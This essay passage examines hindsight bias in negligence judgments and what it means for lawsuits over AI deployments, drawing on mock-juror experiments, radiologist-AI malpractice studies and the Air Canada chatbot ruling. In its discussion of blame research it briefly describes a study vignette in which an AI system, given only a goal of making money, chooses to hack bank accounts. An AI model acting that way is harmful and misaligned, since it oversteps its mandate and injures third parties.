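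The 10% line is a harder problem. Students who ruled against the city gave similar probability estimates whether they had heard the meeting or the trial (about 16% and 18%), and so did students who sided with it (about 7% in both). Many simply chose 5% or 15%. Perhaps they decided first whether the city was at fault and then picked a number on the matching side of the line. Kamin and Rachlinski think the line distorted the estimates but not the verdicts. If they are wrong, knowing about the flood may have directly changed how much students blamed the city, and the students may have chosen their probabilities afterward. The bakery wins under either explanation, but the difference matters to anyone hoping to correct jurors by giving them a reliable probability, because that works only if their verdicts depend on it.

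The groups were also small, so the true gap between foresight and hindsight could be anywhere from about 10 to about 55 percentage points. The evidence that the warning didn't help is weaker still, because with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point drop in findings of liability. Earlier studies had also found that alerting people to the bias doesn't help, though. The remedies that had worked made people write down reasons why things might have turned out differently, which the judge on the tape did not ask for.

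The experiment also cannot settle whose estimate was better. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest there may be a foresight bias, where people assume that whatever has not happened yet will not happen. The planning group's estimate of 9% shows little sign of this, since it is slightly above the 8.3% that results from assuming a flood in every dangerous year.

Other experiments have also found hindsight bias. *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases* (Dixon, 2025) describes one in which Hastie and colleagues (1999) asked some people whether a railway should be allowed to run on a hazardous stretch of track. They told others that a train had derailed there and spilled toxic material, and asked whether the railway had been negligent to run on it. The second group rated the accident as more foreseeable and favoured making the railway pay punitive damages. A systematic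 review, *Hindsight bias and law* (Giroux, Coburn, Harley and colleagues, 2016), found that the bias affects five areas of law, including negligence, medical malpractice and patents.

### Tests on judges

In England, a judge sitting alone decides almost every negligence claim, and American juries hear only a small share of civil suits. If trained judges could ignore outcomes, the students' verdicts would matter much less.

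Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges, who handle preliminary matters and some trials, for five common errors of judgement, including hindsight bias. All five significantly affected the judges' decisions. The judges did somewhat better than lay people on two of the errors, but not on hindsight bias. The two were framing effects, where the wording of a choice sways people, and the inverse fallacy, where people confuse the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence.

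In a later German experiment on negligence itself, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) recruited 84 judges at training courses. The judges were about 31 years old on average and had between one and eight years of trial experience. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, which summarises the article, they all read about a criminal case, but only some were told its harmful outcome. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more foreseeable, and for that reason were more likely to find the defendant negligent. They believed they would have foreseen the harm to a much greater extent than the judges without that knowledge actually did.

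The difference disappeared when Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked how foreseeable it was that some kind of harm would occur. They suspect that the two groups understood this question differently, since judges who knew the outcome probably had it in mind while the others had to guess. Another possibility is that judges can tell fairly well, even afterwards, whether conduct was risky in general, but misjudge how foreseeable the particular outcome was. That would matter a great deal to the payments firm. Anyone would have expected its agent to close some accounts by mistake. The claim that the firm should have expected the agent to misjudge people who had moved abroad is much more open to hindsight bias, and claimants have a strong reason to describe the harm that specifically.

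American judges have also passed one such test. Police in the United States normally need probable cause, or good grounds to expect evidence of a crime, before searching someone's property. A judge may rule on this beforehand, when the police ask for a warrant, or afterwards, when a defendant objects to evidence found without one. In the second case, the judge knows the search found something. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three experiments in which 900 state and federal judges considered cases of both kinds. Their rulings did not shift with whether they knew the search had found evidence. Lay people did worse on similar questions in the earlier experiment, where students and potential jurors were more sympathetic to a man suing the police when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence.

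Two of these studies found the bias in judges, and the largest did not. The type of question may explain the difference. American courts have ruled on searches in thousands of cases, so a judge can compare the facts with precedents and needn't ask how likely the search was to succeed. The German judges had to say how foreseeable a harm was, which depends much more on impression. If so, a case about an AI agent is closer to the German experiment, because there are so few precedents on how to deploy one, and judges may become better at ignoring outcomes as such cases accumulate. This explanation is only a guess, however. The young German judges may instead have been less practised than the American ones.

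Careful thought may not cure hindsight bias. The Palo Alto summary explains that people who learn of an event look for its causes, and pay attention to evidence that pointed towards it while neglecting evidence that pointed the other way. The bias therefore comes from effortful reasoning, and tends to vanish when people are too busy to reason. After an AI incident, an investigator with the agent's complete logs can trace a wrongful closure back through each step to the address table, and every step will look like a warning. The thousands of closures in which the same steps led to a correct result will not come up unless someone asks about them.

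### The replication record

All of this research grew out of experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. People who knew how a situation had ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who did not know. They did so even when Fischhoff told them to ignore the ending or asked them to answer as someone without the knowledge would. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing many classic findings in their field, so it matters whether this one holds up.

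*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's public catalogue of replications, lists three attempts, one successful and two failed. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, so a typical person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who did not. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. Seda and colleagues (2025) also failed to find the effect in a preregistered study (one whose plan is published in advance), and concluded that Fischhoff's experiment had low replicability.

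The count of two failures to one success is misleading. Both failed attempts also examined symptoms of depression, and their titles are so alike that they may come from a single line of work. A non-significant result in a small sample is weak evidence against an effect, and 890 people is a large sample for such an experiment. Still, the failures suggest that the effect is less dependable than textbooks imply and may depend on the story or the reader. Experiments about blame and carelessness are more useful evidence for a court, and most of those done with students and potential jurors have found the bias.

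Dixon's University of Waikato thesis seems at first to be an exception. In its first experiment, 245 Americans read about a father who kept a gun at home and had an aggressive son. The father locked the gun safe in some versions and left it open in others. Some participants also learned that the son had taken the gun to school and shot a classmate. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the likelihood of this at 3.56 on average, while the others rated it at 2.91. Dixon concludes that hindsight raised the estimates of probability but did not affect perceptions of negligence and culpability.

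The experiment couldn't really establish the second half of that conclusion. Before choosing a sentence, every participant learned of the shooting and heard that a jury had already found the father guilty. Nobody judged his negligence without knowing the outcome, so there was no comparison group. The thesis does show that people can give odd answers about probability. Participants rated the shooting as equally likely whether or not the father had locked the gun away, but on average they gave him a sentence about two and a half years longer if he had left the safe open. They evidently cared about the precaution, but the probability scale didn't capture that.

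### One careless farmer and one lucky one

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten preregistered experiments, with 2,043 participants, on why people make such judgements. In the first, 169 people read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection since then, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low. In the other, an unforeseen downpour floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

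People who read about the deaths thought the flood had been more likely and that Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry year. They agreed more strongly that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, which is how American criminal law defines negligence, and they blamed her more. They made these judgments even though they had read that nobody saw the downpour coming.

A statistical analysis suggested that the deaths made the flood seem more predictable from where Ms Russel stood, which made her seem more negligent and so raised the blame. Once Kneer and Skoczeń accounted for predictability and negligence, the deaths had no significant further effect on blame. Everyone was asked about predictability, negligence and blame in that order, though, so the chain may partly reflect the questionnaire. By contrast, about two thirds of the deaths' effect on punishment was direct.

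These results don't show whether people are making a mistake by their own standards, because they might believe that outcomes ought to count. To find out, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 other people both stories together, with a second farmer, Ms Miller, who made the same choice as Ms Russel but had different luck. They repeated this with a story about a man who speeds through a crossing on a usually deserted road and either meets nobody or hits another car and injures its driver. The table gives the size, in standard deviations, of the outcome's effect when people saw only one farmer, and the share of people who rated the lucky and unlucky characters the same when they saw both.

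| Judgement | Effect when people saw one farmer | Same rating for both farmers | Same rating for both drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely the harm was | 0.66 | 79% | 72% |
| Whether the person had reason to expect it | 0.78 | 80% | 78% |
| Negligence | 0.61 | about 80% | 90% |
| Blame | 0.70 | over 60% | 86% |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 49% | 48% |

In the farmers' two probability figures, answers up to five points apart on a 100-point scale count as the same, because people had trouble placing the slider exactly. Most people who can see that only luck separates two characters call them equally negligent. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the large effect on people who saw only one story is a bias, because it departs from a standard people themselves accept. They make an exception for punishment, where about half the participants thought the unlucky character deserved more.

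The comparison proves less than they suggest about how likely the flood was. Someone who reads only about the disaster might sensibly raise their estimate, since a flood is some evidence that floods are common there. Someone who reads about two identical farms, one flooded and one dry, has the same evidence about both and should give both the same figure. Equal ratings are therefore consistent with either bias or sensible updating in people who read only about the disaster. But learning from the flood can't justify a different view of what Ms Russel had reason to expect, because the flood had not yet happened. A negligence court asks what she had reason to expect, and the outcome affected people's answers to that question more than their estimates of how likely the flood was.

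The second story gave much the same pattern as the first, which is reassuring. All the participants in the farmers' experiments were Americans recruited online, and their ratings do not translate directly into verdicts. The remaining six experiments tested ways of reducing the bias, with mixed success.

### What people mean by "reasonable"

Negligence law relies on the word "reasonable", but Kneer, one of the two researchers, has argued that jurors may not mean by it what lawyers do. Kneer's *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* (2022) replaces Ms Russel with Mr Garcia, the owner of a logistics firm. The title refers to the ordinary bus passenger whom English judges imagine when they set the standard of care. Mr Garcia buys five cargo ships and must decide how often a contractor should check their safety systems. The options range from monthly to yearly, and he chooses the second-cheapest,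 every six months. After 15 months, either nothing has gone wrong, or a system has failed and a ship has hit a rock and spilled 40 tons of oil.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the reasonableness of Garcia's choice at 5.24 when all went well and 3.96 when the ship sank. In a second experiment, each person rated the choice before and after learning the outcome. Those who heard about the spill lowered their rating from 5.43 to 4.09, while those who heard that all was well raised theirs slightly, from 5.12 to 5.40. Giving a rating in advance made no difference to people's final ratings.

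People might have reasoned that the failure showed six months to be too long. Kneer ruled out that explanation in a third experiment, about a doctor who prescribes a drug with a 3% chance of damaging the liver. He analyzed only the 125 participants who still put the risk at 3% after learning the outcome. Beforehand, both groups rated the reasonableness of the prescription at about 5.5. Afterwards the rating was 5.98 if the drug had worked and 4.51 if it had harmed the patient.

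Kneer thinks the ordinary concept of reasonableness takes outcomes into account, so people who revise their ratings are using the word correctly. The law has assumed that it uses the word in the everyday sense. If what jurors mean by "reasonable" does depend on results, he writes, the reasonable person standard becomes "strict liability in fanciful disguise". Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless.

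The experiments support this less firmly than he suggests. People who lower a rating after a disaster may be using a concept that takes outcomes into account, or they may be making an error that they would admit if someone pointed it out. To tell these apart, Kneer and Skoczeń showed people two characters who made identical choices but had different luck. None of the three experiments on reasonableness did that. Kneer and Skoczeń also had people estimate the probability of a flood before and after learning the outcome, found that the outcome still affected the later estimates, and treated that as bias. Treating the same pattern as a bias in one study and a feature of the concept in the other requires further argument.

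Even so, the doctor experiment counts against the usual account of hindsight, on which a juror who has the right probability should reach the right verdict. It suggests that correcting the probability solves only part of the problem. If Kneer is right, a judge would have to tell jurors that "reasonable" has a special meaning in law, and that a choice that was reasonable when it was made stays reasonable whatever happens afterwards. The harm lowered the doctor's average rating only to 4.51, which is still above the midpoint of the scale, so people on average leaned towards calling the prescription reasonable.

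### Careful deployers and biased judgement

The students at Stanford had a clearer rule than most jurors get. The judge told them which information to use and reduced the case to one probability, but most still ruled against a decision that their peers had thought correct. Hindsight could bias more of the judgments in a lawsuit over an AI agent, because the parties would also dispute what a precaution would have cost and how much harm each error did.

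Knowing about the flood raised the average estimate by about two fifths. If hindsight had the same effect on a jury estimating the error rate of the payments firm's agent, the jury would read evidence of a 0.5% rate as 0.7%. That is still below the 0.75% at which checking every closure pays for itself, so the firm would narrowly win. A firm whose evidence pointed to 0.6% would lose. Its expected harm was $24,000, less than the $30,000 cost of the checks, but the jury would see a rate of 0.85% and a harm of $34,000. One small experiment can't support a precise forecast, and the real distortion could be larger or smaller.

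Firms that expect such treatment will change what they do. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that if courts' mistakes about risk all lean one way, people will spend more on safety than the risk justifies. Economists have generally assumed that these mistakes are random and cancel out. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model in which company auditors take excessive care because they expect judges to be biased. The firm with a 0.6% error rate would pay $30,000 to avoid $24,000 of harm, and if the checks gave thieves more time to empty stolen accounts, other customers would lose money too.

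Lawmakers might try to compensate by going easier on defendants, for instance by making them liable only for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). Bigus and Georgiou find that neither this nor a cap on damages is generally a good remedy, at least for auditors. If extra caution is welcome from companies that put untried AI agents in charge of other people's money, particularly because those companies may tend to underestimate the risks, that is an argument for setting a higher standard openly. Deployers could plan for it, whereas a standard that rises only after something has gone wrong mostly penalises the unlucky ones.

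## Telling jurors the error rate: the radiologist experiments

If people who know about a disaster overestimate how likely it was, one remedy is to give them a risk figure measured beforehand. A Brown University group led by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and the radiology researcher Grayson Baird has tried something close to this on mock jurors. In the group's stories, a patient sues a radiologist over a missed abnormality. In some versions, an AI tool has examined the same image.

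### A missed bleed, with and without AI

The first experiment appeared in the medical journal NEJM AI in 2025. It had 1,334 participants, of whom 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. Each read one of five versions of the case. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, an AI tool either found the abnormality or also missed it, and participants either were or weren't told how often the tool was wrong.

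Two error rates came up. The false omission rate is the share of scans cleared by the tool that do contain an abnormality, and participants heard that it was 1%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that turn out to be normal, and they heard that it was 50%. Everyone then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who said no, and so sided with the patient or family, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

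| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

An AI tool that also missed the abnormality made no clear difference to the radiologist's defence. A tool that caught the bleed raised the share of jurors siding with the patient by almost 17 percentage points, and disclosing the tool's false discovery rate removed that increase entirely. In the cancer case, disclosing the error rates lowered the patient's share by only 7 and 6 points, and with about 136 people in each group, those drops could easily be chance.

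The experiment tested whether information about a tool's reliability affects people's verdicts, and in the brain bleed case the effect was large. It can't show how much of the blame came from hindsight, because all the participants knew that the patient had come to harm.

### What a juror does with an error rate

Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". A juror who believes this will think the radiologist overruled a tool that was almost certainly right. Learning that half of the tool's alarms are false corrects that mistake, so the juror is right to be more lenient.

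But a 50% false discovery rate also means that half of the flagged patients are bleeding. Looking at a scan again, or asking a colleague to, takes a few minutes, and a missed bleed can cause permanent brain damage. By the Hand formula, a warning that is right half the time is a strong reason to take extra care. The patient's lawyer would surely make this argument, but nobody made it in the experiment.

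The researchers suggest another explanation, that hearing about one party's errors makes people more forgiving of perceptual errors in general. That would be less reassuring, because jurors would be reacting to the mention of error and not to the number. A version of the experiment with a false discovery rate of 5% would help tell the explanations apart, because the penalty for ignoring the tool should return if jurors are using the number.

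A jury would need to know how common bleeds were to interpret the 1% false omission rate. If only one scan in a hundred contained a bleed, a broken tool that never flagged anything would have the same rate. If bleeds were much more common, the rate may suggest that the tool rarely misses one and that this bleed was unusually difficult to see.

### Reading the scan twice

A follow-up with 282 participants appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In its scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. An AI tool correctly flags the brain scan, but the radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient receives a blood thinner and suffers irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, with the AI result already available. In the other, the radiologist reads it first without the AI and then again with it.

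*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist read it twice. The true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The scan, the warning and the injury were identical in both groups. The figure for one reading is close to the 72.9% in the first experiment, so the penalty for overruling a correct AI looks fairly dependable.

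Crediting the radiologist who read twice seems fair, because anyone can judge that precaution without knowing how the case ended. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone, and an unaided first reading guards against that. A harsher juror might reply that this radiologist missed the bleed twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the researchers did not ask participants for their reasons. They also changed the number of readings and the order together, so it is unclear whether a single reading before the AI result would have worked as well. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether reading twice helps when the AI misses the abnormality too.

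The penalty for refusing AI advice extends beyond radiology. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to Germany. In the experiment, a cancer patient is harmed after a doctor chooses either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. On a scale from 1 to 7, American participants rated the reasonableness of the unusual dose at 5.16 if an AI system had recommended it and 4.74 if the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice.

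The gap was larger among 248 German physicians, at about 0.75 points, while German lay people showed almost none. German courts rely heavily on physicians as appointed experts, so physicians' opinions count for more than those of lay people. The treatment and the injury were the same in each comparison, so the AI's advice alone changed the judgement.

### A warning at the time and a re-analysis afterwards

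A court that forbids hindsight can still hear about an AI warning that existed when the radiologist read the scan. The warning was part of the available information, like the notices on the American target records before Minab. Jurors should ignore only that this particular warning proved correct. They should ask what a careful radiologist does with such warnings in general, including the false ones.

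Running an AI tool on the image after the harm is different. In an Ohio case, *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital*, a woman sued over a June 1998 mammogram that a radiologist had read as normal. By the time doctors found her cancer about eighteen months later, it had spread to 17 of the 19 lymph nodes they examined. Before the trial, a defence expert digitised the 1998 films and ran them through computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots. The software marked nothing. Ridley's *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door* reports that the jury found unanimously for the radiologist and the appeal court upheld the use of the result.

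The expert offered this analysis as evidence of how hard the cancer was to see, which is legitimate in principle because the films themselves dated from 1998. The inference is weak, though, because such software misses cancers that radiologists can identify. The radiologist had never seen the analysis, so it could not show what he or she knew. Nobody knows how much the analysis influenced the jury.

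The claimant's side can do the same thing, with a greater danger of hindsight. Diagnostic Imaging warned that lawyers could use later, improved versions of the software to argue that a cancer had been detectable all along. A later program's success in finding the tumour doesn't prove that the earlier version could have found it. Results also vary from run to run. AuntMinnie (2005) quotes a healthcare lawyer's example of a film that the software processes several times and marks in the crucial place only once. An expert who knows where the cancer was could rerun the software until the mark appears.

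Hindsight also affects how jurors judge human experts. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. Researchers call the general effect visual hindsight bias. Health Imaging's *'Visual hindsight bias'* describes evidence that it helps explain why a second radiologist who knows the diagnosis finds lesions on an earlier mammogram that the first did not report.

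A fairer re-analysis would use the software version available at the time, mix the disputed image in with others from the same period, and report everything the software flagged. Running the launch version of the payments firm's agent on accounts as they stood before launch would show roughly what a pre-launch test would have found, which would help a court decide what the firm should have known. Running a 2030 model on the same accounts would not show this. But the launch version may no longer exist by the time of the lawsuit, so the firm's own pre-launch tests may be the only good evidence.

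### Other ways to counter hindsight

Of the remedies researchers have tried, stating the probability outright has the best support. Kneer and Skoczeń, who ran the strawberry farmer experiments, also compared three remedies. Having people estimate the risk before learning the outcome, or think about other ways events could have turned out, reduced the effect of the outcome but did not remove it. Having an expert state the probability as it stood beforehand worked best. The students in the flooded bakery experiment heard 60 years of river records but had to work out the probability themselves, so knowing about the flood could influence their estimates.

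In Kneer's experiment with the doctor, the harm affected people's ratings even when the probability was agreed. In a real trial, the two sides may not agree on a probability. Each may hire its own expert, so a jury might hear 0.5% from one and 2% from the other. A figure recorded before the harm is more credible than either, provided the test behind it was sound.

Warning jurors about hindsight is easier, but there is less evidence that it works. A warning from the judge failed in the bakery experiment, and Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suspected that such warnings come too late. Conklin warned half of 132 online participants before they read about a case. One case involved a prank with a fake gun that gave an elderly man a heart attack, and the other involved a speech at a political rally, after which two politicians were killed. Those who read the warning put the likelihood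 of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the others.

That is a large difference, but Conklin had no group that estimated the risk without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell whether 41.9% is the right answer or an overcorrection. The warning said that people tend to overestimate, and some participants may have lowered their estimates because they thought they were supposed to. Conklin also did not compare giving the warning early with giving the same warning late.

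An older study that Conklin reviews casts doubt on the theory about timing. Mock jurors received a warning about hindsight bias only after reading a case against an auditor. A short explanation of the bias made no difference, but a longer one worked. The longer one included a list of things the auditor could not have known, such as a deepening recession, and a statement that it was unfair to use them. Naming the facts that jurors should ignore may therefore matter more than warning them early. In the payments firm's case, a judge would tell jurors to disregard the particular fault that the developer announced six months after the launch.

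Courts can also split a trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they hear about the harm. Studies of this have had mixed results. Defendants win more often in split trials, but jurors can guess that somebody got hurt, and an injured claimant may have to testify in the first part. The payments firm's customers have no visible injuries, so a split could keep jurors from learning how many there are and what they lost. Jurors could still guess what kind of customer was harmed, because the customers' lawyers would have to mention people who had moved abroad to argue that the firm should have tested the agent on them.

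Making people write down alternative outcomes has reduced hindsight bias in laboratory experiments since the 1970s, but it has worked less well in legal settings. Mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of alternative outcomes showed less bias, but the method made no difference to practising American state judges. Conklin doubts that a court would let lawyers give jurors written exercises. An English judge sitting alone already writes a reasoned judgment and could easily include the alternatives, though the result with American judges suggests this might not reduce bias.

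### Whom people blame when an AI acted

An error rate helps jurors judge how careful the deployer was, but they must also decide who was at fault, which is harder when an AI agent is involved. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI system that makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's ability to foresee the harm at 81 out of 100 and the user's blame at 87. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, those ratings were 42 and 50.

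It makes sense to excuse a user who never mentioned hacking, but the same leniency might benefit a deployer that should have known better. A company that gives an agent a broad goal and wide access creates the risk that the agent will pursue the goal in harmful ways, and jurors who focus on the surprising method may overlook that.

A person who works alongside a machine may get too much of the blame. Avery tested cases in which a machine hands control to a human, including a crash in a semi-autonomous car, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. Participants put most of the fault on the human, ahead of the machine, its developers and the company responsible for it, even when the human had little chance of doing better. When one person handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally between the two. Teaching people how difficult such handovers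 are partly corrected the bias.

If the payments firm paid an employee to approve closures at a rate of one every few seconds, jurors might blame the employee for inattention. That would not protect the firm from its customers' claims, but it could distort the case, because the jury might never examine the firm's decision to give the employee so little time.

People even assign some of the blame to the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault in stories about generative AI, such as one in which a system deletes business data. Participants could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company offering the system, and the system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the system in at least one story. The researchers then told all participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide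 the fault again.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Much of this shift was rescaling, where people kept the same proportions among the remaining parties. But in 26 of 95 answers, the victim or user received more than rescaling would explain. One participant first gave the victim 10% of the fault and the AI 15%, then raised the victim's share to 25%. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, that change would cut an award for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

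The payments firm falls somewhere between the user and the company in these stories, because it runs an agent that somebody else built. The agent's share of the blame would most likely shift to customers who ignored an email asking them to confirm a new address. A judge who told the jury only that AI systems cannot be at fault might make this worse. It would be better to direct jurors to the firm's decisions, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce recommends for false statements by chatbots.

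### Mock jurors and real juries

In these experiments, people read a short story alone, answered a few questions and heard no cross-examination. Researchers use such stories because most malpractice cases settle privately, and the rest can take years.

Deliberation could strengthen or weaken the effect of telling jurors the error rate. As a rough model, suppose that a jury of twelve sides with the majority at its first vote, and that its members think like the participants in the brain bleed experiment. When the AI had found the bleed, about 92% of juries would start with a majority for the patient, compared with about 35% if they also heard the false discovery rate. Deliberation of that kind would magnify the effect of the error rate. But one juror who pointed out what 50% means for the patient could undo it, and the experiments had no such conversations.

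The percentages are also a poor guide to how often doctors lose in court. Participants read only a brief account, with no expert witnesses, and more than half sided with the patient even when no AI was involved. The differences between the groups are more informative, because these limits applied to every group.

### An error rate recorded before launch

Jurors do take a measured error rate into account, which is the most useful result for a deployer. In the experiments, the figure helped a doctor who had overruled the tool or had missed the same thing it missed. No experiment tested a company defending an agent it had chosen to deploy. The nearest comparison is the radiologist who agreed with a tool that had a false omission rate of 1%, and the figure clearly helped that radiologist only in the brain bleed case.

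The payments firm's 0.5% is a false discovery rate, the share of closures that are mistaken. To make it useful in court, the firm should record the test date, the version of the agent, the accounts tested, and who saw the result before launch. It should also measure how often its own staff wrongly close accounts. Jurors who assume that software is nearly perfect may find even 0.5% shocking unless they know that people had been making the same mistake 1% of the time.

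The record will also include unfavourable evidence, such as a 4% error rate on old addresses or notes in which the agent marked its own decisions as doubtful. Firms may be tempted to delete it. Radiologists also debated whether to keep the marks made by detection software, and by 2005 an engineer at one vendor believed that its customers had discarded more than 8 million of the software's readings. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified as an expert in malpractice cases, advised keeping them. He told AuntMinnie that failing to produce an analysis can look like hiding something, and that a doctor is better off defending a mistake than having no data.

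## Air Canada's chatbot, and when a bad outcome is evidence of carelessness

When a deployer offers no record of its tests, a court has little to judge except the mistake itself. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal found the airline careless without any evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot. That may still have been the right result, because a mistake is sometimes good evidence of carelessness. Whether it is depends on how often careful firms make the same mistake, and a court can sometimes measure that when the mistake came from software.

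### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces the reply from a screenshot. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

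This was wrong, because the airline did not give the discount after travel, and the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said so. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two one-way flights and applied for the discount within a week, but the airline refused it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

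Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case on the documents. He treated the case as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He held that the airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care to make accurate statements.

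Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. On the size of the loss, Moffatt said an airline employee had quoted about C$380 each way over the phone, and the airline offered no other figure. Rivers inferred that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case, and accepted C$380. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

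### What the finding of carelessness rested on

Rivers noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he mentioned no testing, earlier complaints or error rate in his decision. He stated in one sentence that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", and then explained that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. That is a good reason for calling Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable, but it has no bearing on what the airline did beforehand.

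The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman made this criticism in his blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). He thinks the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and arguing that the message was inaccurate but not negligent. He points out that courts had long held organisations responsible for their automated tools. But that rule only establishes that the statement was the airline's, and a careful person can still make a false statement. English law draws the same distinction, and Gregson's *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person* cites the House of Lords' view that an error may or may not be negligent.

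The employee's promise to update the chatbot came three months after Moffatt booked, so it isn't evidence of what Air Canada knew before then. It shows what the airline knew in February 2023, and would help a customer whom the chatbot misled in March show that the airline was careless.

The result still looks right, for a reason Rivers did not give. Sookman later added that, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, the airline had not used AI to develop the chatbot. If it gave fixed answers, everyone who asked Moffatt's question received the same wrong one, and the correct rule was one click away on the airline's own site. Anyone comparing the two would have caught the mistake in minutes, so the wrong answer is strong evidence that nobody checked. A chatbot that writes each reply with a language model might state the wrong rule once in a thousand conversations even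 after careful testing, so a single screenshot of its mistake would be much weaker evidence of carelessness.

### Bayes' rule for a single harm

Wittlin gives a general account of when an outcome is evidence. It counts in favour of one side to the extent that it was more likely to happen if that side's story is true than if the other side's is. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. For a deployer that has caused harm, it says:

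odds of carelessness after the harm = odds before × (chance of harm if careless ÷ chance of harm if careful)

Suppose that 20% of deployers are careless, and that harm follows 5% of careless deployments and 1% of careful ones. Among 1,000 deployers with one deployment each, the 200 careless ones would produce 10 cases of harm and the 800 careful ones would produce 8. Careless deployers account for 10 of the 18 cases, so learning that harm occurred raises the probability that a deployer was careless from 20% to about 56%.

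On these figures, a civil court that knew only that harm had occurred could just about find the deployer careless on the balance of probabilities. Small changes to the figures alter the result:

| Careless deployers | Harm if careless | Harm if careful | Chance of carelessness after one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 56% |
| 5% | 5% | 1% | 21% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 83% |
| 20% | 3% | 2.5% | 23% |
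| 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

In the second row, few firms are careless, so most harm comes from careful ones. In the fourth, the available precautions barely work, so careful firms do almost as badly as careless ones. The last row describes the payments firm. An agent that closes 10,000 accounts will close some wrongly whether its error rate is 0.5% or 2%, so finding one wronged customer is no evidence of carelessness. The number of wronged customers and the kind of mistake may still be evidence of it.

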